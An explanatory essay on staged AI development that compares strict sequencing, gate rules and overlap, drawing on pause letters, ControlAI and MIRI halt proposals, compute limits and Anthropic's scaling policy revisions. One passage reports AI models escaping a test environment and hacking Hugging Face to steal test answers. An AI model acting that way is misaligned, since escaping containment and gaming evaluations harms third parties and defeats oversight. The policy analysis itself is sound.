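# Strict sequencing of safety, verification, observability and governance in staged AI development

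## What the phases are and what strict sequencing means

In staged AI development, developers and governments divide the building of advanced artificial intelligence into phases and set conditions for moving from one phase to the next. Drug development works similarly. A company first gives a new medicine to a few volunteers to learn whether it is safe, and only later to hundreds of patients to learn whether it works. In AI, the phases usually concern four abilities that people would like to have before systems grow much more powerful: building a system that reliably does what its makers intend, checking both the system and the company behind it, seeing what systems are doing while they run, and intervening through institutions.

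Strict sequencing is the rule that a phase may begin only when the phase before it is complete. People who argue about the rule often mean different things by "before" and "complete", which causes some of their disagreement.

The question is pressing in late 2026 because AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Researchers call this cycle recursive self-improvement, and if it speeds up, there is less time to finish each phase of safety work. In June Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code. It also called for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, the first leading developer to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of several companies followed in July with an open letter. In September Anthropic's chief executive wrote in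 *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. The same month, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). By early December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

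The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), requests less than its reputation suggests. It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, without necessarily halting them. Its signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

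An early copy of the letter had 1,171 names, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The list had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about it on August 2. Zvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduced a rough count, based on LinkedIn figures, in which about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed, with Anthropic heavily overrepresented. Senior people signed at a much higher rate.

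### The four kinds of capacity

Safety foundations are the knowledge and methods that developers need to build a system that reliably does what they intend. One product of this work would be a training method that stops a model from hiding its mistakes, along with experiments showing which models the method works on and where it fails. The experiments matter as much as the method, because a developer who wants to use it on a larger model has to know whether it also works there.

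Verification means checking that a claim about AI is true. The claim may be about a system ("this model will not help a stranger write malware") or about the conduct of a company or state ("we have stopped training larger models"). Checking how chips are used helps verify the second kind of claim. Advanced AI requires enormous numbers of specialized chips, so an inspector who can establish what the chips were doing learns a good deal about what their owner was building. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sketches one such check, in which auditors with extensive access inside AI companies would confirm that, for example, at least 70% of computing power goes to running models for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose code and outputs the company publishes. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including private work on stronger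 models.

Observability is the ability to see what AI systems and their developers are doing while they do it. Its simplest product is a monitoring log, a record of the commands an AI agent gives and the outside computers it contacts, which a person or another program reviews. An incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 illustrates the need for observability. Two of its models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

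Seeing a problem does not fix it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, made roughly this complaint about the letter's call to "strengthen oversight". In comments that Zvi reprinted, he granted that oversight might sound nice but asked how it solves the problem.

Governance capacity consists of the laws, institutions, staff and powers that a society needs to set rules for AI and enforce them. Its clearest product would be a regulator that can order a company to stop a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 is weaker. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, so companies can later withdraw.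 Governments can also have power without much of an institution to direct it. According to Nolan, in the two months before the letter, the Trump administration restricted some advanced models and released others "with few rules or transparency", and export controls stopped access to two Anthropic models for several weeks.

### Checking your own system and checking someone else's

Verification covers two tasks that need different tools. In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, a short talk on AI governance, Trager (2025) distinguished them by who controls the system. In system verification, the checker controls the system and can question it at will, which Trager compared to asking it what it was doing last night. This task is close to the ordinary engineering question of whether the builders built the system correctly.

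In compliance verification, another party controls the system and tries to convince the checker that it has followed a rule or that its system has some property. The checker faces all the technical difficulties of system verification, plus new ones because the other party may withhold information or lie.

The two need not mature together. A company might have excellent tests for its own models but no way to prove the results to a rival without revealing trade secrets. An auditor who knows nothing about making models honest can still confirm that a data center's chips spent the month serving customers. Anyone proposing a "verification phase" therefore has to specify which kind of verification they mean. A plan that puts all verification after all safety research may delay work that never depended on that research.

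Trager also gave a reason to doubt that safety research can stand alone as a finished first phase. Competing developers balance safety against performance, since long testing, for instance, delays a product's release. If researchers find a way to make systems safer at every level of performance, developers may respond by increasing performance until much of the added safety is gone. Each developer would find it easier to hold back if compliance verification could confirm that the others were holding back too. Trager made this argument with a sketched graph and no measurements, so it describes what could happen but not how often it does. If the mechanism is real, finishing safety research and leaving verification for later might lead to better-performing AI with little additional safety.

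### Carlsmith's three factors

Another set of terms, common in this debate, divides the subject differently. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer development or hold it back when safety requires it.

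In an earlier essay, from March 2025, Carlsmith explains how the factors fit together. Every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it can build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation locates its edge, and restraint keeps the frontier from crossing it. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime (safety progress) and a rather weak flashlight that shows where it is (risk evaluation). They must also be able to stand still until they have cleared the way ahead (restraint).

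These factors map onto the four capacities only loosely. Safety progress is close to safety foundations. System verification and observability both contribute to risk evaluation, while governance and compliance verification provide much of the restraint. The capacities also overlap. Carlsmith remarks that making systems safe and understanding when they are safe are closely tied. A researcher who runs experiments on a new training method is doing both at the same time, so it is hard to say when the safety phase ended and the verification phase began.

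The explorers need all of the factors at every step, so the factors are not phases either. The explorers need restraint from the moment they enter the cave, while the lamp and the flashlight are still poor.

### Two questions about order

Capability ordering is the question of whether oversight must be in place before AI systems become more capable. Construction ordering is the question of what order the parts of oversight must be built in. A town with a new swimming pool faces similar questions. It can require a fence, a lifeguard and a list of rules before anyone swims, without caring whether the fence or the list comes first.

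Lifland and colleagues are close to that position. They hold that the US government could require companies to pace their most advanced work today "with essentially no further preparation", though preparation would make the pacing less burdensome and more effective. If danger looks close, they would start with the crudest measure, a temporary pause on improving the leading models, and bring in finer measures as auditors and assessors become able to run them. They are strict about limiting capability but flexible about the order in which safeguards are built. Amodei, who wants slower progress but no halt, is also flexible about order, and writes that the three steps of the plan in that essay "do not need to be taken strictly in order".

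The opposite combination is also coherent. Someone might think that a legislature should pass no binding rule until engineers agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities, and that nobody should train inspectors until there are rules to inspect against, but see no reason for companies to wait in the meantime. This person is strict about construction and relaxed about capability. They probably wouldn't expect to be on the same side as people who want a moratorium, but both say that things must happen in the right order.

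Many real positions are conditional. Before the Hugging Face break-in, Zvi considered a general slowdown premature but wanted companies and governments to start laying the groundwork for one immediately. He would also have required any individual company that failed its safety tests to pause training until it passed. *Pacing the Frontier* takes no position on whether capability development should wait now, and it asks for technical and governance tools together, without putting either first. Carlsmith calls this sort of preparation "building the brakes".

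### Three rules for moving on

People who agree that all four capacities matter still need a rule for when work may proceed. Under strict sequencing, they complete each phase before beginning the next. Under a gate rule, they must meet stated conditions before taking the next step, and the step after that needs a new decision. Under overlap, they start a later phase before finishing an earlier one and accept that they may have to redo some work. The following example shows the same four products under each rule, in an imaginary country whose companies are about to train a stronger model.

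| Capacity and product | Complete the phase | Pass a gate for the next step | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety foundations: training method | Researchers finish the method before any other work starts | Researchers show that the method works well enough for the next model | Companies use an early version while researchers revise it |
| Verification: chip-use check | Engineers start on the check once the method is finished | Inspectors can confirm how much computing power the next training run uses | Inspectors read company records while engineers design a better check |
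| Observability: monitoring log | Companies start logging once the check works | The log covers everything the next model will do inside the company | Companies log what they can and rebuild the log when inspectors find gaps |
| Governance: regulator | The legislature creates the regulator last | The regulator can stop this training run | The legislature passes a short law now and amends it later |

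The strict column has a problem if governance comes last, because no regulator would exist during the earlier phases to keep companies from training stronger models. Anyone who is strict about both capability and construction would need another source of restraint until then, such as a promise among the companies or a blunt emergency order. Putting governance first would avoid this problem, but the regulator would have few tested methods to require and no dependable way to check on anyone.

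Carlsmith favors something close to the gate rule, with restraints that apply again at each new level of capability. This is much like a responsible scaling policy, a company's published commitment to match its safeguards to what its models can do. Carlsmith thinks the idea of one long pause, after which the race resumes as before, is likely to mislead. A system of repeated restraints needs a way to halt further progress ("red-lighting") and a way to approve the next stage when it is safe enough ("green-lighting"). Green-lighting is more delicate to arrange between countries, because joint evaluators might have to see algorithms that each country would rather keep secret. The conditions for approval also have to be achievable, since a gate that no developer can pass has the same effect as a ban. An OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, quoted by Zvi, promised to resist a world of "endless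 unachievable gates to proceed".

Overlap can also be combined with gates. A government could let researchers, engineers and legislators build all four capacities at the same time, and still forbid the next training run until each is good enough for that run. Some of the parallel work would go to waste. For example, if a new training method changed how a model records its reasoning, engineers might have to redesign a log they had just finished.

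### Complete for which models?

The meaning of strict sequencing depends on whether a phase must be complete for the models in use today, for the next generation, or for any model that anyone might build.

If testing on today's models is enough to complete the safety phase, developers could finish it, build a much stronger system and find that their methods do not work on it. For example, if researchers have tested a training method only on models too weak to recognize a test, they have little evidence about how it will work on a model that can. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the letter said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well "when it matters".

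If the phase must cover any possible model to count as complete, it may never end. The OpenAI employee who worried about unachievable gates also thought that alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals match what people intend, "isn't an issue you solve once". Carlsmith likewise does not assume that anyone solves the problem "once and for all", and warns against waiting for formal proof or near-total consensus before lifting restraints, because a long delay has its own risks. People who read "complete" this way are in practice asking for a halt with no end date. They can defend that position, but they should be explicit that it is a halt.

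Finishing the work for only the next generation is the more workable standard, and it changes the rule. Researchers would finish the safety work for one model, developers would build that model, and researchers would then reopen the safety phase for its successor. For capability ordering, this is the same as the gate rule. Strict sequencing would govern only the order of work within each round, where people would finish safety before starting verification, and verification before starting observability. Whichever standard they choose, they also need a way to tell whether they have met it.

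The same ambiguity affects the other capacities. A regulator can be fully established in law and still have no engineers on its staff. A check on chip use can become inadequate even if it doesn't change, because, as Carlsmith points out, better algorithms allow whatever computing power escapes the inspectors to produce more capable AI. A check that misses a few percent of the world's chips might be good enough this year but far from adequate in a few years.

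## The case for completing each phase before the next

People who want each phase finished before the next one starts usually want laws against building superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking) to come before safety research. They would do the rest of the work while those laws are in force. This makes them strict about when more capable AI may be built. It also puts governance early in their plans, which avoids the problem of having no regulator during the other phases.

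### ControlAI's three phases

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a multinational consortium for advanced AI, a global cap on the computing power used to train any one system, and safety evaluations that developers would have to pass before critical experiments. ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, arranged similar measures into three phases, numbered from zero, in *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, explained the phases that autumn in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

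In Phase 0, Safety, countries pass laws and set up institutions that keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. A critical blog post, *Note 1* (2024), lists the four conditions that these measures have to satisfy:

- No AIs improve other AIs.
- No AI can break out of its environment.
- No AI is "unbounded".
- No AI reaches a superhuman level at general tasks.

Breaking either of the first two conditions would undo all the other limits, because a model could then help build another that exceeds the cap on abilities, or leave its closed test environment. An AI is unbounded if its developer cannot say in advance what it will be able to do. Miotti compared setting bounds to designing a bridge, where engineers calculate how many cars it can carry before anyone drives across. Developers can easily set bounds for a system that only reads cancer scans. Doing so is harder for general-purpose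 models, though a developer might show, for example, that a model's training data contained no chemistry. For the fourth condition, ControlAI would license models according to the computing power behind them. It would also treat any model that outperforms human remote workers as having crossed the threshold, in case a better algorithm made a small model unexpectedly capable.

Phase 1, Stability, is meant to keep competition between countries from undermining those laws. ControlAI proposes an international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to monitor computing power and check that countries enforce the safety conditions. With a limit on the size of each data center, a cheating country would need years to assemble enough chips for a forbidden training run. The plan also includes a joint laboratory called GUARD, which would do research too risky for private companies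 and share the results with member countries once it had proved them safe.

In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists learn to build "transformative" AI, which could automate much of human labor but would stay under human control. Superintelligence is still not the goal. The work depends on a science of intelligence that would let researchers measure a system's capabilities and predict what a new one will do. Miotti pointed out that people once couldn't measure temperature either, and began by noting how hot and cold water felt on their hands. If researchers could find the level at which AI could overpower people, developers could stay a safe margin below it, as engineers do with other hazards.

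The order is fixed because each phase protects the next. Without Phase 0, someone might build superintelligence before the international agency exists. Without Phase 1, a single country that stopped cooperating could restart the race while scientists were still working out how to measure what they were building. The plan therefore puts governance first, compliance verification second and most of the safety foundations last. This nearly reverses the sequence in which researchers first make AI safe and legislators then write the rules.

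ControlAI is less strict about when work on each phase begins, and only the building of more powerful systems has to wait. Miotti wanted governments to start measuring AI against human workers straight away, and said mathematicians could already work on precise specifications of what an AI must not do, "without waiting for a full general theory of intelligence".

The 20 years is how long the Phase 0 measures must be able to hold off superintelligence, rather than a timetable, and Phases 1 and 2 have to fit within it. Miotti called the figure a "forcing function". It let ControlAI ask whether its full list of measures, if countries adopted all of them, would really keep superintelligence out of reach for that long. The figure also allows for how slowly governments build institutions, though Miotti thought the work might take less time if they hurried. Docker suggested that, in principle, the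 ban should last until the problems are solved, with 20 years as a figure for people to rally around, and Miotti agreed.

The condition that no AIs improve other AIs has become harder to impose since it was proposed. *Note 1* argued in 2024 that a rule against AI playing a "major role" in AI development would turn out either too restrictive or too weak, because nobody could say how much help from a coding assistant counts as major. ControlAI replied, in the comments under *A Narrow Path*, that its rule covers only "found systems", which come from mathematical optimization rather than a human programmer. Another commenter answered that this description fits ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. Miotti's own example of a clear violation was GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. By that standard, Anthropic would now clearly violate the rule, since Claude models write most of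 its internal code. A government that adopted Phase 0 today would have to make companies give up a way of working they already depend on, which is much harder than preventing them from adopting it.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a more exact version. It sets out a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The central rule restricts training according to the number of arithmetic operations used. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and inspectors would monitor the run. Below 10²², training would be unrestricted.

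The upper limit on training compute is low enough that nobody could legally train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B again. By the paper's figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limit, governments have to know where the chips are. Police and intelligence agencies would search for existing ones, using sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips must be tracked even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, however small their share of the total.

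The coalition would also restrict research, because better algorithms could still improve models if only computation were limited. The paper calls research bans "normally a bad idea" and proposes a narrow one, with exceptions for specialized uses such as self-driving cars. The paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, few enough for governments to check through interviews and whistleblower programs. Inspectors would also look at the methods used in permitted training runs, where a new algorithm would be evidence that somebody had broken the research rules.

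The halt would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. The authors leave the details open, but suggest that governments might first want to see:

- an alignment field with a record, over years, of solving the problems it takes on
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
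- a cautious, globally monitored project to do the building

Governments could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The authors think all this could take decades. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known version is a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute released it on October 22, 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will do the work "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than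 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists in history. Scher and colleagues now present their agreement as one way to implement this prohibition.

The second condition is unusual because engineers could prove a system safe and still not satisfy it. People may object to superintelligence for other reasons, such as the loss of their jobs. The institute's US poll provides some evidence that the public is wary. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

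The signatories interpret the sentence differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of them, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. On that reading, development does not proceed by default, and developers have to show why it should. The Statement lists no phases and assigns nobody to decide when a consensus exists.

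### Why stop first?

The main argument is that a failure could be irreversible. People usually make a technology safe by surviving its failures and learning from them. But a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone or take control permanently, and then nobody could correct the mistake. Researchers do not yet know how to give such a system the right goals, so they must learn how before anyone builds it.

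On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Docker raised the counterexample of steam engines, which engineers built before they had a theory of them and improved as they failed. Miotti replied that a factory explosion or a plane crash, though tragic, leaves other people alive to learn from it. AI developers also have no theory comparable to the one physicists used to calculate whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

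The argument does not depend on disaster being likely. MIRI's research scientists do think it is likely, and MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. But Scher and colleagues build their case on a 10% chance of extinction, which they say is a common estimate among experts. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

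The argument does not settle how capable a system must be before people could not recover from its failures. Below that level, developers can learn from mistakes such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, and opponents of a halt tend to believe that lessons from weaker models will carry over. Scher and colleagues answer that much tougher alignment problems will probably appear only in systems above that level. If so, years of practice on weaker models could leave developers confident but unprepared. Nobody can test this directly without building the dangerous system.

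Another argument is that nobody can forecast well what a model will do. Developers have scaling laws, which are observed patterns linking the computation that goes into a model to how well it performs. According to Miotti, developers can use these to predict that ten times the computation will give a more powerful model, but not to predict when a model will write code as well as a person or become good at persuading people. Developers sometimes discover new abilities a year after testing. If they cannot tell where the danger begins, a limit set close to the suspected point may already be past it, so governments should set the limit well below that point. This is part of why MIRI's threshold is below the level of models already in use. A low limit also forbids a lot of harmless AI, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Better forecasting would weaken this argument, since governments could then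 safely allow more, but it would barely affect the argument from irreversibility.

Timing also affects how invasive controls need to be. Developing a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors can find. Running a finished one takes far fewer, and anyone who gets a copy can do it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would therefore have to control how people use computers as well as how developers train models, which Scher and colleagues warn would be more invasive. Miotti similarly argued that the more people have powerful systems, the more surveillance it takes to keep everyone safe, so people who care about privacy have a reason to favor early limits.

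Models that can automate AI research are especially troublesome for limits on chips, because they could find algorithms that need less hardware. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to come before any such model existed. It may already be partly too late for that, and a halt that began today would probably need some of the controls on use they had hoped to avoid.

### What a year of delay does to monitoring

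Delay also makes monitoring harder, because algorithms improve and a given level of capability takes less computation to reach. MIRI reports that the computation needed has historically fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes C operations today would take C ÷ 3ᵗ after t years.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ operations today, and a developer could reach it with 10,000 chips in about a month. If the trend continues and the run length stays the same, the number of operations and chips required will fall.

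| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,111 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 123 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²² | 14 |

At first, inspectors are looking for a large data center. After just over two years, the run falls below the threshold for MIRI's ban and needs only approval. After six years, it fits on 14 chips, under the 16-chip limit, so the owner would not have to put them in a monitored facility.

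A government can respond by lowering the limits. *Keep The Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes an international agency that would lower its cap on computation as algorithms improve, and raise it only given something like a provable guarantee of safety. But each reduction brings more computers under inspection. If algorithms kept improving for long enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Progress is also uneven. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

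This arithmetic makes a strong case for locating chips early, but it does not require a halt. A government that wanted AI development to continue would have just as much reason to find the chips now, while dangerous projects are still large. Advocates of a halt also argue that governments should not wait for more proof before stopping development. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

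### A strict plan with gradual stages

Scher and colleagues know that no government will sign their treaty right away, so in an appendix they sketch how countries might reach it in six stages. They call the sketch "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

| Stage | What governments do | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, begin tracking chips and start research on verification | None |
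| 2 | They set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of very large training runs | None |
| 3 | They negotiate the ban and the research restrictions, and test ways of checking how chips are used | Under negotiation |
| 4 | The agreement takes effect | In force |
| 5 | Countries work on alignment, misuse, economic disruption and the concentration of power | In force |
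| 6 | They put the solutions into practice and develop superintelligence safely | Relaxed for safe development |

In this scenario, the strict boundary comes before stage 6, because nobody may build superintelligence until countries have solved the problems of stage 5. Everything before that is gradual. Research on verification begins in stage 1, before there is any limit to verify, and the two governments try out their checks on each other while still negotiating what the checks will enforce. The order in which capabilities advance is therefore strict, but the order in which safeguards are built is quite flexible.

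The gradual approach is risky because training remains unrestricted through the first three stages. If those stages took three years, the computation needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold on the trend the authors use, and their draft limits would be much too loose by the time the limits took effect. The authors' case against waiting therefore also applies to a slow version of their scenario. They accept the risk because governments can begin stage 1 now, while the political will for stage 4 does not exist.

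### Would countries join, and would they stay?

Under ControlAI's plan, countries restrict their own companies in Phase 0, but GUARD, the laboratory whose results they are supposed to share, does not come until Phase 1. A government that moved first would be at a disadvantage while its rivals carried on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US alone paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only around six months.

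On the podcast, Docker asked Miotti why a country like Nigeria should join the agreement if its economy might grow faster outside it. Miotti answered that countries outside would face the same danger of extinction as members, and that members would receive GUARD's technology. Docker questioned whether they would, since powerful research can often do harm as well as good. Miotti conceded that GUARD might release some results only through special channels, perhaps only to member governments. Members would therefore have to wait for benefits they could not be sure of receiving.

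The simplest remedy is to offer the rewards earlier, for instance by giving countries a share in GUARD as soon as they adopt the Phase 0 laws. This would make the plan more attractive but its phases less separate. Scher and colleagues already propose giving members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with possible sanctions on countries that refuse. Even so, they admit that as of mid-2025 neither the US nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They hope leaders will change their minds once they understand the risk. A leader who believed in a 10% chance of extinction would need little extra encouragement, but one who did not might find any reward too small.

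Keeping countries in the agreement may be harder still. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, argues that any treaty will be vulnerable because whoever breaks it and builds a well-behaved superintelligence stands to gain so much. Incentives can also change during a long halt. A country that imports its AI chips risks losing them if it cheats, but that risk shrinks once it can make its own.

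MIRI's draft tries to deter countries from leaving. A country that left would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and accept that other members might still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence. MIRI acknowledges that penalties did not stop North Korea from leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and pursuing a bomb. For governments that want stronger guarantees, it suggests switches that would let the US and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. It also considered getting rid of the chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but chose to keep them so that people could go on using today's AI. As a result, a country that openly broke the agreement might be able to move fast. Manheim would add a public agreement to punish any defector by more than it gained, which would need no new machinery.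 This public agreement is meant partly for a future superintelligence built by cheating, which could learn from it how people wanted the cheating to be put right.

The halt could also fail even if no one left it. If algorithms kept improving at the usual rate, the computation needed for a given capability would fall to a third after one year and by a factor of more than three billion after 20 years. If research restrictions halved the pace, the 20-year reduction would still be about 59,000-fold, and the chip limits would be useless long before the end. If the restrictions slowed research to a tenth of its usual pace, the reduction would be only ninefold, which governments could handle by lowering the thresholds. A halt lasting decades therefore depends on suppressing nearly all of the relevant research, which is difficult because a few people working on algorithms are much harder to find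 than a data center.

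## The case for matching safeguards to each step in capability

A halt lasting decades would require a great deal from governments, and many people who worry about the same dangers would settle for less. They think a developer about to train a somewhat stronger model should have safeguards that can handle that model, but can leave the protections for its distant successors until later. In Carlsmith's terms, the frontier may advance as long as it stays inside the safety range.

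Part of the appeal is practical, because it is hard to write a useful list of protections for a model that nobody has built. Anthropic tried to specify controls for future levels of capability and found such lists "overly rigid", according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The policy now calls for stronger arguments as the danger grows. To argue that a fairly weak model will not sabotage its developer, the developer may only have to show that the model lacks the ability. For a stronger model, the developer would need some combination of restricted access, monitoring and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive.

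Gates also give a company a commercial reason to build safeguards, because it cannot proceed until it has built them. Anthropic counts this "forcing function" among its policy's past successes. The effect depends on the company believing that it would have to stop.

### Threshold, safeguard and stop rule

A company's safety framework works as a complete gate only if it has a capability threshold (what a model can do that calls for more protection), a required safeguard (the protection itself) and a stop rule (what the company may not do until the safeguard works).

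A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic runs classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous material. It also controls which trusted users are exempt from the classifiers, pays outsiders to find ways around them, and protects against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A stop rule would make this plan binding by forbidding the company to release the model, or perhaps even to train it, until these protections were good enough.

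Capability thresholds are hard to write. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It would also count a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if automated research was plausibly a large part of the cause and further acceleration seemed likely. Because yearly gains multiply, doubling the pace squares the gain made in a year. For example, if developers' computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms both normally triple each year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace, developers would make two years of gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

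Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision covers a case where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant or slows because something else holds it back. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed in that case, since the trend might continue. This is reasonable if the aim is to catch runaway progress. But it also means that a company could hand much of its research to AI without crossing the threshold, and that the company itself sets the threshold.

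### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped capabilities into AI Safety Levels and attached protections to each. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its ability to comply, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

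In October 2024 Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed how it would judge when they were necessary. It replaced tests chosen in advance with a general case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also allowed six months of improvements between full assessments instead of three, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. It dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger point because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had models at the level below. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, but the changes made decisions about whether to proceed depend more on its own judgment.

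Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective February 24, 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Firstpost reported that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the current version, 3.4 from July, Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise based on a prediction that a unilateral pause would backfire.

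Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy calls for strong safety arguments at every threshold, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. Some commitments to delay remain in an appendix, but they depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
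|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it can |
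| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the most worrying situation, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. In that situation, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. In April 2026 it clarified that it could pause even when none of the listed situations applied, but it did not commit to doing so.

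People still dispute how firm the old promise was. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Whatever employees said, Anthropic wrote the policy, judged its own compliance, and could change the terms with its board's approval.

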